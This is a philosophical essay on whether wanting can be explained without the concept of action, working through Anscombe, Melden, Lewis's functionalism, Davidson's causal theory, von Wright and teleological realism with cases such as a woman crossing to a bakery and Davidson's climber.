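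Some creatures can't have certain wants because they can't perform the corresponding actions. A monkey can't open a bank account, as Anscombe notes in *Practical Truth*, and a cow can't pay debts. A monkey could press the right keys on a bank's computer, but it would not be opening an account, because it has no part in the practice of banking. For the same reason, nothing it did could express a want to open one. A parrot or a language model can produce the sentence "I want a biscuit next Wednesday", but whether it thereby expresses a want depends on what else it can do.

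### A cat, a plant and a thermostat

In §47 Anscombe says that we ascribe intentions to animals, and describes a cat that crouches and slinks along with its eye fixed on a bird. The cat satisfies both of her conditions. It knows the bird is there because it can see and hear it. When the bird looks up, the cat freezes, and when a bush is in the way it may turn aside, so at times it gets no closer or even moves away. We count these moments as movement "towards" the bird only because we see the whole performance as stalking, which describes an action. The repair of Russell's definition failed for the same reason in the case of the man who walks away from an apple tree to fetch a ladder.

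The cat's behaviour also leaves some questions about what it wants unanswered. We can find out whether it wants to eat the bird or play with it by waiting to see what it does after catching it, as with the pin. But if the cat would stalk any small fluttering thing in the same way, there may be nothing further to find out about whether it wants the bird as a robin or merely as a small fluttering thing.

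A plant on a windowsill bends towards the light because the cells on the shaded side of its stem grow longer than those on the bright side. This is movement towards something, so whether the plant is trying to get the light depends on the knowledge condition. The plant responds differently to light and dark, but that is not enough for sensation, or a rope that shrinks when wet would have sensation too. The cat's responses are more varied. When it sees a bird, it may stalk, wait, go round a bush, or do nothing because it has just eaten, whereas the plant bends when light comes from one side. This is a reason to say that the plant does not know of the light, though variety comes in degrees, and worms and jellyfish fall somewhere in between.

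Other philosophers attribute wants or appetites to plants. On the view in *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, the plant wants light just as the thirsty geranium wants water. In *All for the Good*, Oderberg (2015) ascribes appetites for growth and health to plants, and defines the good of a living thing as the fulfilment of its appetites. But by "appetite" he means a natural tendency, and he applies the notion even to the characteristic behaviour of a water molecule. Although the plant does need light and tend to grow towards it, neither the need nor the tendency amounts to wanting in Anscombe's sense.

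A simple thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as it cools and switches on the heating, which warms the room. People say that the thermostat "wants" the room to be at twenty degrees. But if somebody holds a candle under the strip, the heating goes off and the room freezes, and the thermostat does nothing to correct this. It would be just as accurate to say that it wants the strip to be straight, or the switch to be open, because the only thing it can do fits all three descriptions. The cat would give us some reason to choose between descriptions like these, because it would lose interest in a stuffed bird after one sniff and go on looking for a live one.

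## Melden's argument that desire cannot be explained without action

Melden argued in *Free Action* that nobody can say what a want is without relying on the idea of action. This is a problem for philosophers who define an action as a movement that comes from a want, since they must first explain wanting without that idea. Anscombe could say that a cat shows its want by stalking a bird because she was not trying to define action.

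### Subtracting the movement

In §621 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks what is left over if I subtract my arm's going up from my raising it. A want is one possible answer, but philosophers have also suggested an act of will, a feeling of effort or a motive.

The word "subtract" suggests that raising an arm is a sum, with the arm's movement as one part. Some concepts do work like this. Taking "man" away from "bachelor" leaves "unmarried", which we can understand without knowing what a bachelor is. But taking "coloured" away from "red" leaves nothing we can describe without mentioning red. If raising an arm is like being red, Wittgenstein's question has no informative answer.

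Melden rejected acts of will as an answer. According to *The Logical Connection Argument* (Cam, 1978), he objected that we can understand an act of will only as the willing of a particular movement. That leaves wants as the remaining candidate. Melden also claimed that wants cannot cause action, but his argument about definition is separate, and someone who thinks wants are causes still has to answer it.

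### The circle

Melden's example is a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. The driver is hungry, there is food round the corner, and he wants to let other drivers know that he is about to turn. Suppose someone defines his raising his arm as his arm's going up together with a desire. Melden's argument against this runs as follows:

1. If we explain one thing as a combination of two others, we must be able to understand each of those two without already understanding the first.
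2. So if raising an arm is an arm's going up plus a desire, we must be able to understand the desire without the idea of raising an arm.
3. The desire therefore cannot be the desire to raise one's arm.
4. It could be the desire to signal, but signalling is an action too. If action *in general* is movement plus desire, the desire cannot be a desire to do anything.
5. So the definition works only if we can explain desires to do things by desires of another kind, such as the desire for food.
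6. But nobody can understand the desire for food without the idea of wanting to do something.
7. So action in general is not movement plus desire.

Melden's argument rules out defining action in general by desire, but not defining particular actions that way. A philosopher could define raising an arm by the desire to signal, signalling by the desire to turn safely, and turning by the desire to reach a café. Each definition might be informative, and none mentions the action it defines. But each mentions some other action, so a reader who didn't know what an action was couldn't learn that from these definitions.

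Someone might avoid the circle by saying that the driver wants *his arm to go up*. This is a want for something to be so, and it mentions only a bare movement. It is an odd description of the driver, who cares about his arm only because he wants to signal. The desire and the movement together also aren't enough for action. If a stroke patient wants his arm to go up while a physiotherapist lifts it, both are present, but he has not raised his arm. The definition would have to add that the desire produced the movement.

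### Wanting food and wanting to get it

Melden concentrates on the other possible solution, which is to start from desires for things. On this proposal, the driver has a desire for food, and saying that he wants to signal only means that he has this desire in a situation where he needs to signal to get the food. Melden tests the proposal by asking whether someone can want a thing without wanting to do anything to get it, and whether someone can have the thing he wants without wanting to do anything with it.

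Melden accepts that people can want food and do nothing to get it. A man may be tied up and gagged, fasting on his doctor's orders, or looking at food he would like to eat but that disagrees with him. These cases do not show that someone can want food without *wanting to get it*. The man who is tied up presumably wants very much to get it, and the man who is fasting wants to eat but has a stronger reason not to.

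A harder case is a man who sees food in a shop window and has no money. He could get the food only by stealing it, and he does not want to steal. Melden denies that the man therefore wants the food without wanting to get it, because if that followed, temptation would be impossible. A man who is tempted wants to get something even though he would do wrong by getting it. If his scruples removed that want, he would have nothing to resist. Melden adds that the man need not be tempted, since he may want the food and stay comfortably in control of himself.

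Melden thinks the case misleads us because we forget that, in taking the food, the man would be doing at least two things, getting food and stealing. He wants to take it under the first description but not the second, just as the woman on her way to the bakery intentionally crossed the road but did not intentionally hold up the cyclist.

Cam quotes a later passage where Melden says it is "logically essential" to wanting a thing that one wants to do something suitable with it. Suppose someone hands the man a loaf, and he does not want to eat it, sell it, give it away or even keep it. We would then have little reason to say that he wanted bread, as with Anscombe's man who asked for a pin and forgot about it.

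Melden is right about the man outside the shop, but "want to get" doesn't always refer to something a person wants to do. People want to get better, and to get letters from their children. A patient on a feeding tube may want food only in the sense that he wants nourishment to reach him, and would be content if a pump delivered it while he slept. He wants to get food, but getting it is not something he does.

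Food also suits Melden because it is something people use. A football supporter who wants his team to win has no plans for the victory, and he may not want to do anything to bring it about. If someone offered him a way to help, he might refuse, because he wants the team to win without help from him. We can understand his want perfectly well, so it is not true of every want that the person wants to do something about it. (Whether a being that was unable to do anything could have wants like this one is a further question.)

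However, the supporter's want does not rescue the proposal Melden was attacking. To explain how the driver's desire for food leads to his desire to turn the corner, we have to mention his belief that *by turning* he will reach the food. Turning the corner is something he does, so the belief involves the idea of action even if the desire for food does not. To keep that idea out of both, we would have to say he believes that food will follow if his arms and legs move in certain ways.

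### How much the argument establishes

The first four steps show that a philosopher who hopes to explain both action and desire cannot define each by the other. They don't show which definition he should give up. He could keep defining action by desire and explain desire by pleasure, or he could explain desire as a readiness to act and leave action undefined.

The concept thesis needs the further claim that nobody can understand even a desire for food without the idea of wanting to do something. The food cases support this less than Melden supposed, because they show at most that whoever wants food also wants to get it. Two things can always occur together, as hearts and kidneys do, and we can still explain one without the other. Perhaps people who want food always want to get it too, but we can explain the first want without mentioning the second.

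If Melden is right that we cannot explain wanting without reference to acting, then the concept thesis is true. It doesn't follow that action is more basic than wanting, because it may also be impossible to explain acting without reference to wanting. Melden's example of the driver suggests this. He holds that to give the driver's motive is to say more fully what the driver is doing, namely letting others know that he will turn. If so, we need to refer to the driver's wants to say what his action is, just as we need to refer to actions to say what he wants. Melden attributes the apparent gap between bodily movement and action to a failure to see the "logical relation" between wanting and acting, and a relation of that kind can hold in both directions.

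### Defining several terms at once

Two ideas can depend on each other without the circularity being a problem. Suppose that one number is four more than another, and that the two add up to ten. We have described each number by its relation to the other, yet we can work out that they are seven and three. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, the philosopher David Lewis (1970) developed a way to define words on the same principle, and his method is the best reply to Melden.

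In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) introduces the method with a detective story. A detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X had been Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The guests have never heard these names and know only what the story tells them about X, Y and Z. X is whoever did everything X does in the story, including giving the pipe to Z, and Z is whoever took the pipe from X. If the guests then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other three people, they have learned who X, Y and Z are.

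To put this generally, we write a theory as one long sentence, T[*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ], where *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the new terms and we already understand all the other words. Then we replace the new terms with variables:

∃*x*₁ … ∃*x*ₙ T[*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ]

This is the theory's *Ramsey sentence*, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It states that there are some things, whatever they may be, that are related as the theory describes. We can now define all the new terms together:

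(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) = the one and only (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) such that T[*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ]

The new terms appear only on the left side of the definition, so it is not circular. If nothing comes close to fitting the theory, or if several sets of things fit it equally well, the terms do not name anything.

Lewis treats everyday psychology as a theory of this kind, made up of platitudes that everybody knows about how perceptions, mental states and behaviour affect one another. He calls the story that our ancestors invented this theory a myth, but a good one if our words for mental states mean what they would have meant had it been true. Most of the platitudes have to be right, but not all of them.

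Here is a very small theory about the woman who goes to buy bread. It has two new terms, *W* for her wanting bread and *B* for her believing that the bakery has some:

- Going without food tends to cause *W*.
- Seeing loaves in the bakery window tends to cause *B*.
- *W* and *B* together tend to cause her to go to the bakery, and neither does so alone.
- Eating bread tends to end *W*.

Its Ramsey sentence is:

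∃*x* ∃*y* (going without food tends to cause *x*, and seeing loaves in the bakery window tends to cause *y*, and *x* and *y* together, but neither alone, tend to cause her to go to the bakery, and eating bread tends to end *x*)

If only one pair of states fits the Ramsey sentence, then the first state is wanting bread and the second is believing that the bakery has bread. This identifies each state partly by what it does in combination with the other, but the sentence contains neither "want" nor "believe".

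Definitions of this kind are better than ones that tie each want to a single piece of behaviour. If the woman thinks the bakery has sold out, she may stay at home and still want bread. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes Blanca, who wants some coffee. She is disposed to order coffee when someone offers it, but only if she has no stronger desire to avoid it.

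The little theory is too small to distinguish a desire for bread from plain hunger, because both fit it equally well. Francisco points out that we can call a baby hungry and mean only that it is in a certain bodily state, not that it desires anything. We would have to add more platitudes to separate hunger from the desire, such as that somebody who wants bread in particular will pass over the cake. A full theory also could not have a separate term for every possible want. Lewis suggests treating belief as a single relation between a person and whatever she believes, and we can treat wanting in the same way.

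If Lewis is right, platitudes that connect wanting something with getting it partly determine what "want" means. This would explain why Melden's examples are persuasive, since a want for food with no tendency towards getting it sounds like a contradiction. Lewis counts the "strong odor of analyticity" about such platitudes, their air of being true by definition, as evidence for his account.

### How to describe what the woman does

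The method works only if we already understand every word we did not replace with a variable. In the little theory, these words include the phrases "go to the bakery" and "eating bread". In their ordinary sense, both phrases refer to actions, so we have used the concept of acting to say what wanting is.

This may be a perfectly good account of wanting alone. Lewis lets us start from any word we understand, even if we don't know how to analyse it. But a philosopher who starts from "going to the bakery" in the ordinary sense has accepted the concept thesis, and cannot then explain action as movement that wants and beliefs produce. Speaks (2004), in *Is functionalism compatible with psychologism?*, raises the same difficulty about belief. If "behavioural output" in a functionalist theory of belief means intentional action, and we explain intentional action partly by belief, the explanations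 are circular.

Lewis doesn't much mind circular definitions. In a footnote he suggests that we might correctly define the sensation of red as the state that red things tend to bring about, and red as the property that tends to bring about that sensation. Nobody could learn both terms from these definitions, but that doesn't make either of them false. Similarly, it might be true both that wants are states that lead to action and that actions are movements that come from wants. Melden's argument doesn't refute a philosopher who claims only this much, because its first step is about what we need to understand when we explain something. But the claim wouldn't help someone puzzled by Wittgenstein's question understand how raising an arm differs from its going up.

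The other choice is to describe the woman's behaviour as bare movement. Lewis (1974) describes behaviour this way in *Radical Interpretation*. He imagines someone who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl, and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. By "behaviour" he means "raw behavior", which includes the movement of Karl's fingers along certain paths but not his signing a cheque. One of his principles is that if Karl's arm goes up, we should credit him with beliefs and desires that make it a good thing for his arm to go up then. More exactly, the movement Karl makes should have the highest expected utility of all those he might have made. We calculate a movement's expected utility by multiplying the value to Karl of each possible result by how likely he thinks that result is given the movement, and adding up the products.

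Hornsby (1986), in *Physicalist thinking and conceptions of behaviour*, objected to descriptions of behaviour as bare as this. Speaks explains why functionalists use them. Suppose I want some biscuits and believe there are some in the drawer. If the drawer is empty, I won't eat any biscuits, but my arm will still move towards the drawer, so the movement looks like a more reliable effect of my want and my belief than the eating does. Hornsby replied that common-sense platitudes do not connect wants with movements described in this way. Everybody knows that people who want biscuits tend to go and get them, but not that their elbows straighten by so many degrees.

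A functionalist could take the details about elbows from scientific psychology, but Lewis can't, because he excludes specialist findings from the theory "on pain of changing the subject". His principle about expected utility is a better answer, because it covers movements without listing them. According to this principle, people tend to make whichever movements would, if their beliefs were true, best bring about what they want. That is close to a platitude, and it covers the woman whether she walks to the bakery, cycles or hops. However, it requires people to have beliefs about their own movements. Someone signing a cheque believes that signing it will pay his rent, but he may have no idea how his fingers move, or what would happen if they moved differently.

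Appealing to bare movement also brings back what Melden called a gap. He argued that if a desire explains only why the driver's arm went up, it doesn't explain why he raised it, let alone why he signalled. A functionalist can answer that we don't need a second explanation. The physical facts determine what the driver wants and believes, and those wants and beliefs, together with the movement, make it true that he signalled. Lewis treats Karl's cheque in this way. On this view, the signalling is the movement of the arm, described in a way that takes account of the driver's mind, so there is no further event to explain. *Are actions bodily movements?* (2021) defends the view that actions are bodily movements, but acknowledges that fewer people hold it than once did.

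This answer defines an action as a movement caused by wants and beliefs, but some movements caused by them are not actions. Suppose a learner driver wants so badly to signal correctly in his test that his nerves make his arm jerk upwards. His want caused the movement, but he did not raise his arm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* compares such movements to muscle twitches, and notes that Davidson doubted whether anybody could specify how wants and beliefs must cause a movement for it to be an action. If the only way to specify this is "the way in which wants cause actions", the definition of action is circular again.

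The example of the learner driver raises a problem for the definition of action, but not directly for the definition of wanting. A functionalist could define wanting by its role in producing bare movements and leave action undefined. If this succeeded, the concept thesis would be false. The dispute therefore depends on whether the functionalist can describe the whole role of wanting without using the idea of action.

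Lewis's imaginary interpreter may seem to show that he can, since that interpreter starts from physical facts alone. These facts include not just the angles of the woman's joints and her position on the road, but also the state of her brain, her whole history, and how she would have moved if things had been different. The interpreter also assumes that she wants roughly what we would want in her place, so she is more likely to want bread than, say, to wear down her heels. If this is enough to settle that she wants bread rather than shade, the identification thesis is doubtful. But Lewis presupposes that the physical facts determine what people want, to the extent that anything does. He also points out that it would not follow that we could *state* what people want in the language of physics, although he thinks we can. Someone could therefore agree that the physical facts settle what the woman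 wants and still hold the concept thesis.

Lewis offers an alternative to anyone who dislikes raw behaviour. We can require Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he *does*, such as signing a cheque. The physical facts and his attitudes together determine which actions he performs, and his actions limit which attitudes we can ascribe to him. We can look for both at once, because the physical facts constrain the answer. This avoids the objection that Karl has no beliefs about the paths of his fingers, since he does have beliefs about signing cheques. But it uses the idea of his doing something to say what he wants, and the concept thesis is only that we cannot avoid using that idea.

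## Whether wants explain as causes or as ends

Melden had a separate argument that wants do not cause actions, which philosophers now call the *logical connection argument*. The view that wants are not causes was popular in the late 1950s and early 1960s. *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge* (Kietzmann 2022) attributes its decline largely to Donald Davidson, who answered the argument in 1963 and set its defenders a challenge.

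### The logical connection argument

Sparks make gunpowder explode. We can say what a spark is without mentioning explosions, and people had to learn from experience what sparks do to gunpowder. Schumann, in *Von Wright's theory of action and the "Logical Connection Argument"*, uses this example to show how desires are supposed to differ from causes. The argument runs:

1. We can describe a cause without mentioning its effect.
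2. We can't describe a desire without saying what it is for, and a desire that explains an action is a desire for that action.
3. So a desire does not cause the action it explains.

If we try to describe the woman's want as she walks to the bakery without mentioning crossing the road or buying bread, we get something like "a restless feeling", which could go with almost any want. This is why the argument appeals to people who accept the identification thesis.

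### Davidson's reply

In his reply, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the first essay in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson points out that a want is not for one particular action. Suppose the woman crosses at four minutes past nine, left foot first. Her want was not that specific, and crossing a minute later would have satisfied it just as well. She might also have wanted to cross and given up because of the traffic. So "she wanted to cross" and "she crossed" are logically independent, although both contain the word "cross". Schumann reports a similar objection by Frederick Stoutland. Even if we can't describe an intention without its object, it doesn't follow that anyone who has the intention must go on to perform the action.

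Davidson had another reply, which works even if the descriptions of a desire and an action are logically connected. Causation is a relation between events, and it holds however we describe them. If A caused B, then A is the cause of B, so we can replace "A" with "the cause of B" and get "the cause of B caused B". This sentence is trivial but true, and A still caused B. Raatikainen's example, in *Explanation and Understanding Revisited*, is that exposure to radiation causes radiation sickness, even though the name of the illness mentions its cause.

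Some of Davidson's opponents objected that causes require laws, and that no law connects wanting things with doing them. Davidson agreed that there is no such law, but thought none was necessary. A hurricane reported on page 5 of the *Times* might cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of the *Tribune*, even though no law connects events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13. Some law only has to cover the two events under some description, which may come from physics.

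The newspaper example also raises a difficulty for Davidson. "The event on page 5 caused the event on page 13" is true but explains nothing, whereas "the hurricane caused the catastrophe" explains something. If the law that covers the woman's crossing mentions only nerve cells and muscles, Davidson has to say why "she wanted bread" explains her crossing rather than merely picking out its cause, as "the event on page 5" does. *Functional Explanations* (2014) presents a similar worry, that descriptions of people's reasons may be irrelevant to the causal explanation of what they do.

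Davidson's reply defeats the logical connection argument but not the concept thesis. The concept thesis is about how we explain what wanting is, so it concerns our descriptions, not the events they describe. Poison causes harm even though we need the idea of harm to explain the word "poison". Similarly, the woman's want could cause her crossing even if nobody could explain what a want is without mentioning action.

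Davidson uses the concept of action to say what a reason is. A person's *primary reason* for an action is a *pro attitude*, such as a want, towards actions with a certain property, plus a belief that this action has that property. The woman favours actions that get her bread, and she believes that crossing the road is one of them. Davidson did deny that we can define desires by the actions they give us reasons for. Desires also show in our feelings, and in actions they give no reason for, as when somebody who wants a cigarette drums on the table. But this only counts against defining wanting by action alone, and the concept thesis requires only that action have some place in the explanation.

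### Von Wright's version of the argument

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who succeeded Wittgenstein at Cambridge, thought that the argument would work if someone stated it properly. In *Explanation and Understanding* (1971) he discussed intentions instead of wants, and presented the explanation of an action as a *practical syllogism*. The woman's would be:

- She intends to buy bread.
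- She thinks that she can't buy bread unless she crosses the road.
- Therefore, she sets herself to cross the road.

Von Wright argued that we can't verify the conclusion without verifying the premises, or the premises without verifying the conclusion. We can't tell from a film of the woman's legs that she set herself to cross, since she might be sleepwalking, so we have to find out what she was aiming at. We could ask her, but her answer is only good evidence if she intends to tell the truth, and to learn that we must look at other things she does. In the end, we find out whether she intends to buy bread by seeing whether she sets about it. We can verify a cause without verifying its effect, as with a spark and an explosion, so von Wright concluded that the intention and the action are logically connected and are not cause and effect.

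This argument has several weaknesses. We can often see that a man is opening a door without knowing why. We can also learn that the woman intends to buy bread before she reaches the road, by watching her pick up a shopping bag and count her change. Picking up a bag and counting change are actions too, so von Wright may be right that we verify intentions only through actions of some kind. But we can still verify her intention to buy bread without verifying that she crosses the road, and the causal claim is that this intention causes this crossing.

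Even if we could verify the intention and the crossing only together, the intention might still cause the crossing. Scientists sometimes can't test one hypothesis without relying on another, but that doesn't mean the two are logically connected.

Another problem for von Wright comes from his example of a man who intends to kill a tyrant. When the time comes, the man does nothing, although he isn't paralysed and hasn't changed his mind. Von Wright thought it would be dogmatic to deny that the man still has the intention. Schumann objects that this contradicts von Wright's claim that the conclusion of a practical syllogism follows from its premises. Schumann thinks that if the man had the skill and the opportunity, had not forgotten, and nothing hindered him, we would conclude that he didn't intend to kill the tyrant after all.

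Raatikainen criticises another assumption, that an intention can cause an action only if a general law connects intentions of that kind with actions of that kind. Many philosophers now hold that, roughly, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose a king declares war because he believes, perhaps falsely, that a neighbouring country is planning an invasion. If he would not have declared war without that belief, the belief was a cause, even if no general law connects such beliefs with declarations of war. *G. H. von Wright on Explanation and Understanding* (1990) contains the more surprising criticism that von Wright's practical syllogism is itself a lawlike causal principle.

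Two papers of the 1970s tried to save the logical connection argument in other ways. Browne (1975), in *Can Desires Be Causes of Actions?*, assumes about causation only that a cause is contingently related to its effect, meaning that one could have occurred without the other. But he explains logical connection as a relation between descriptions, which seems to expose his argument to Davidson's reply. *Reviving the Logical Connection Argument* (1977) distinguishes four older versions of the argument and adds a new one. It accepts that a modified causal theory could escape the new argument, but holds that the difficulties in finding evidence for that theory would be insuperable. This is a much weaker objection than Melden's, because a theory can be true even if we can't gather evidence for it.

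*Act, Aim, and Unscientific Explanation* (Hauser, 1992) gives the most persuasive reason to think that intention and action are logically connected. In Hauser's example, a man with an overdue loan tells the bill collector that he intends to repay it, knows how to, and is able to, but just doesn't. If people who intend to repay merely *tended* to do so, he could claim to be an exception. But no bill collector would accept this, and Hauser concludes that we treat the principle connecting intention, knowledge and ability with action as true *a priori* (independently of experience). The bank can still use the principle to make predictions, because it can have good evidence before the payment is due that the man intends to pay, and can revise that judgment if he doesn't.

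Davidson could accept all this, since "the cause of B caused B" is also true *a priori*. Hauser's example does support the concept thesis for intentions, because someone who didn't see why failing to repay counts against the man's claim would not understand what intending to repay is. The example supports it less for wants, because Hauser is discussing what a person aims at all things considered. The woman can want to sit in the sun and be able to, yet go and buy bread.

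### Taylor's schema

Charles Taylor took a more constructive approach in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), where he described a form of explanation that could compete with the causal one. In an ordinary causal explanation, something happens because of an earlier condition that we can describe without mentioning any goal. The metal strip in a thermostat bends because it has cooled. In a teleological explanation, something happens because a goal requires it. The schema for a creature with goal G is:

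- In this situation, G requires behaviour B.
- Whenever G requires a piece of behaviour, the creature tends to produce it.
- Therefore, B occurs.

Suppose the woman's goal is to have some bread. The bakery is across the road, so she crosses. If the bakery were on her side, she would not cross, and if roadworks blocked the crossing, she would take the underpass. Her movements would differ in each case, but the same principle covers them all: she does what her goal requires. The principle also covers the man who walks away from the apple tree because he needs a ladder to get the apple.

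"Requires" is too strong, because the woman could often use either the crossing or the underpass. It is better to say that she does one of the things that would get her the bread. We must also allow for mistakes. If the bakery closed down yesterday and she doesn't know, she will still cross the road, even though crossing won't get her any bread. Taylor therefore held that when we explain what people do, the relevant situation is the one they take themselves to be in.

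The schema does not mention action, and B need not be one. People shiver when they are cold because staying warm requires it, but they do not usually shiver on purpose. Grigore (2025) discusses a related account that begins with *homeostasis*, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and other conditions steady. On this account the mark of teleology is *compensation*, which means that a process or a person reaches a certain outcome despite obstacles, or would have done so if there had been any. This may be true of both the shivering and the shopping. So Taylor needed more than the schema to explain action. He added that the goal must be the agent's own purpose and that the agent must be responsible for the behaviour.

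### Teleological realism

George Wilson, G. F. Schueler and Scott Sehon developed this approach into a view called *teleological realism*, after the title of one of Sehon's books. They hold that people really act in order to achieve things, and that we can't reduce this fact to facts about causes. They are a minority, and Sehon complains that the opposite view is "a central dogma in many circles within philosophy of mind" (quoted in Queloz 2018).

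Wilson proposed that someone does a thing intentionally if and only if there is something she does it in order to do. In symbols, where φ stands for any action:

A intentionally φs ↔ ∃x (A φs in order to x)

As *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* observes, Davidson could agree. He would add that a person φs in order to *x* if her beliefs and desires cause her φ-ing in the right way. The two sides therefore disagree only about whether acting in order to *x* can be explained causally in this way. Wilson thought that it could not, and took as basic the idea that an agent directs her movements at an end. In *Reasons and Purposes* (2003), Schueler emphasised deliberation. On his view, to give an agent's purpose is to say what she took to count in favour of her action.

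Sehon had a further motive. According to Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Sehon argues that if everyday explanations of action were causal, everyday psychology would be reducible to physical science, which he thinks it isn't. Stoutland also rejects the reduction, but he denies that it would follow, because he thinks many everyday explanations are causal in a different sense from those in physics. Davidson, too, held that wants are causes and that there are no strict laws about them. So rejecting the reduction doesn't require denying that wants are causes.

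### The reason she had and the reason she acted on

Suppose the far side of the road is in the shade. The woman wants to buy bread and to get out of the sun, and she knows that crossing will let her do both. She crosses, but perhaps only because of the bread. What makes the bread her reason for crossing, when she had the other reason too? Davidson answered that her want for bread caused her to cross and her want for shade did not, and he challenged his opponents to find a better answer. Kietzmann points out that this is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on how bad the alternatives are. Many philosophers think they are very bad. Fritts's *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations* describes the common complaint that non-causal accounts can connect an agent's reasons with what she ought to do, but not with what she actually does.

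Sehon replies in *Free Will and Action Explanation*. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he judges a proposed goal by whether the behaviour was a suitable way for the agent to reach it, whether it was of value to her, and whether certain statements about what she would have done in other circumstances are true. Both goals were of value to the woman and crossing suited both, so the answer depends on what she would have done if getting bread had required her to stay on the sunny side. She crossed for the bread if she would have stayed there, and for the shade if she would have crossed anyway.

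This test usually gives the right answer, but not always. Suppose the woman crossed for the bread and didn't notice the heat because she was in a hurry. If the bakery had been on her own side, she would have had more time, noticed the heat, and crossed to cool down first. The test then implies that she crossed for the shade, which is false. Sehon can reply that his statement holds only if other things are equal, and that it is evidence of her goal and not a definition. But if so, he has not said what makes bread her goal, except that she directed her crossing at getting it.

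Explaining causes by what would have happened otherwise doesn't help the causal theory here. "If she had not wanted bread, she would not have crossed" is also false, because she would have noticed the heat in that case too. Raatikainen acknowledges that such cases are a problem for simple theories of this kind, and mentions that their defenders have more complicated versions.

In ordinary cases, the woman would not have crossed if she had not wanted bread, which is a reason to call her want a cause. If getting bread had required something else, she would have done that instead, which is a reason to say that she crossed in order to get bread. These claims don't conflict, so we need not choose between causes and ends unless somebody tries to reduce one to the other.

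Kietzmann finds another answer to Davidson in Anscombe, who held that people know what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves. On this view, the reason the woman acted on is the one she knows in this way. But people can deceive themselves about their reasons, as in Kietzmann's example of Adrian, who gives money to his friend Betty when she is in financial trouble. Adrian sincerely believes he is doing it to help her, but his actual reason is that he wants to appear generous.

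Von Wright's later view fits Adrian better. He held that the reason someone acted on is the one that makes best sense of the action, given the agent's own account and what we know of his character and the rest of his life. If Adrian comes to agree with his friends about why he gave the money, then on this view he has put facts he already knew into a new picture, rather than discovered a causal connection that was there all along.

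Kietzmann adds that this is how Davidson himself thought we interpret people, and that looking for causes plays no part in it. That may be true, but it concerns how we find out which reason someone acted on, not what makes it the reason. Davidson describes a man who poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Suppose that both motives fit equally well with everything anybody knows about the man. Von Wright would have to say that there is no fact about which motive moved him, but most people would say that there is a fact and we can't discover it.

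Some writers try to find the agent's reason by looking at what his behaviour is *for*, in the sense that hearts are for pumping blood. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, describes Ashwin, who buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. His reason could be that she likes lilies, or that she likes being given flowers. On Ruth Millikan's theory, as Butterfill simplifies it, Ashwin buys lilies because buying them has cheered people up in the past. If it worked because those people liked lilies, then Sarah's liking lilies is his reason. These writers agree with Davidson that beliefs help to cause actions, so they are not teleological realists in Sehon's sense. Butterfill argues that their theory and Davidson's are true of different kinds of action. We sometimes run for a bus without thinking about why, and at other times we act partly because we are aware of our reasons.

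### The climber

The learner driver whose nerves make his arm jerk is a problem for Davidson's theory. Davidson's own example is a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could be if he loosened his hold. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his hands loosen. They have caused the movement that they gave him a reason to make, but not in the right way for him to have let go intentionally.

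In another case, which Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Here we might require events to follow the killer's plan, as David Armstrong suggested. This wouldn't help with the climber, because his plan, if he had made one, would have been to loosen his hold and drop the other man, and that is what happens. The trouble comes earlier, between his want and the movement of his hands. Adding that he must also want to loosen his hold doesn't help, since that want could unnerve him too. In 1963 Davidson believed that somebody could say what "the right way" was without circularity, but ten years later he wrote that he despaired of spelling it out.

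Teleological realists can explain why the climber did not let go on purpose. Suppose the rope had run through a clamp that opened only when he squeezed it. If he had been trying to get rid of the weight, he would have squeezed. But he was unnerved, so his hands would have loosened anyway. Because his movement did not depend on what his goal required, he did not make it in order to reach that goal.

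However, a causal theorist can borrow this idea and say that a want causes a movement in the right way only if the process would have produced a different movement had the agent thought a different one was necessary. This condition excludes the climber's nerves without mentioning action. It is promising, but it seems to admit too many cases. An engineer might read the woman's mind and move her legs by remote control, always choosing the movements that she thinks will get her bread. Her legs carry her across the road, and they would have carried her left if she had thought the bakery was on her left. But the engineer makes her legs move, and it is unclear whether she crosses the road or he takes her across.

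Both sides have trouble with the engineer. The causal theorist could exclude processes that depend on somebody else's actions, but then he would be using the idea of action to explain action. The teleological realist can say that the engineer, not the woman, directs her movements. This is plausible, but it also relies on our knowing who is acting. If we replace the engineer with an automatic device that does the same job, the device begins to look like an artificial nerve, and it becomes natural to say that the woman is crossing the road herself.

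Löhrer (2006) concludes in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen* that the dispute is a stalemate. Causal theorists can't say in causal terms what goes wrong in cases like the climber's, and teleologists have difficulty with what agents would have done in other situations. That seems fair, although the failure to find an analysis of "the right way" doesn't prove that none exists.

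### What each kind of "because" assumes

On Davidson's view, the woman's crossing the road and her holding up the cyclist are the same event, so whatever caused one caused the other. But "because she wanted to buy bread" gives her reason for crossing, not for holding up the cyclist. To give a reason, we have to describe the event as something she did intentionally. So when we explain an event by giving her reason, we already assume that she acted, even if we believe that reasons are causes. We avoid that assumption only if we claim no more than that her want caused her legs to move.

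The causal reading may also presuppose action, depending on how we describe the want. Davidson's description does, because he treats wants as pro attitudes towards actions. A functionalist description in terms of bare movements would avoid this, if it succeeded. So deciding that wants are causes doesn't by itself settle the concept thesis.

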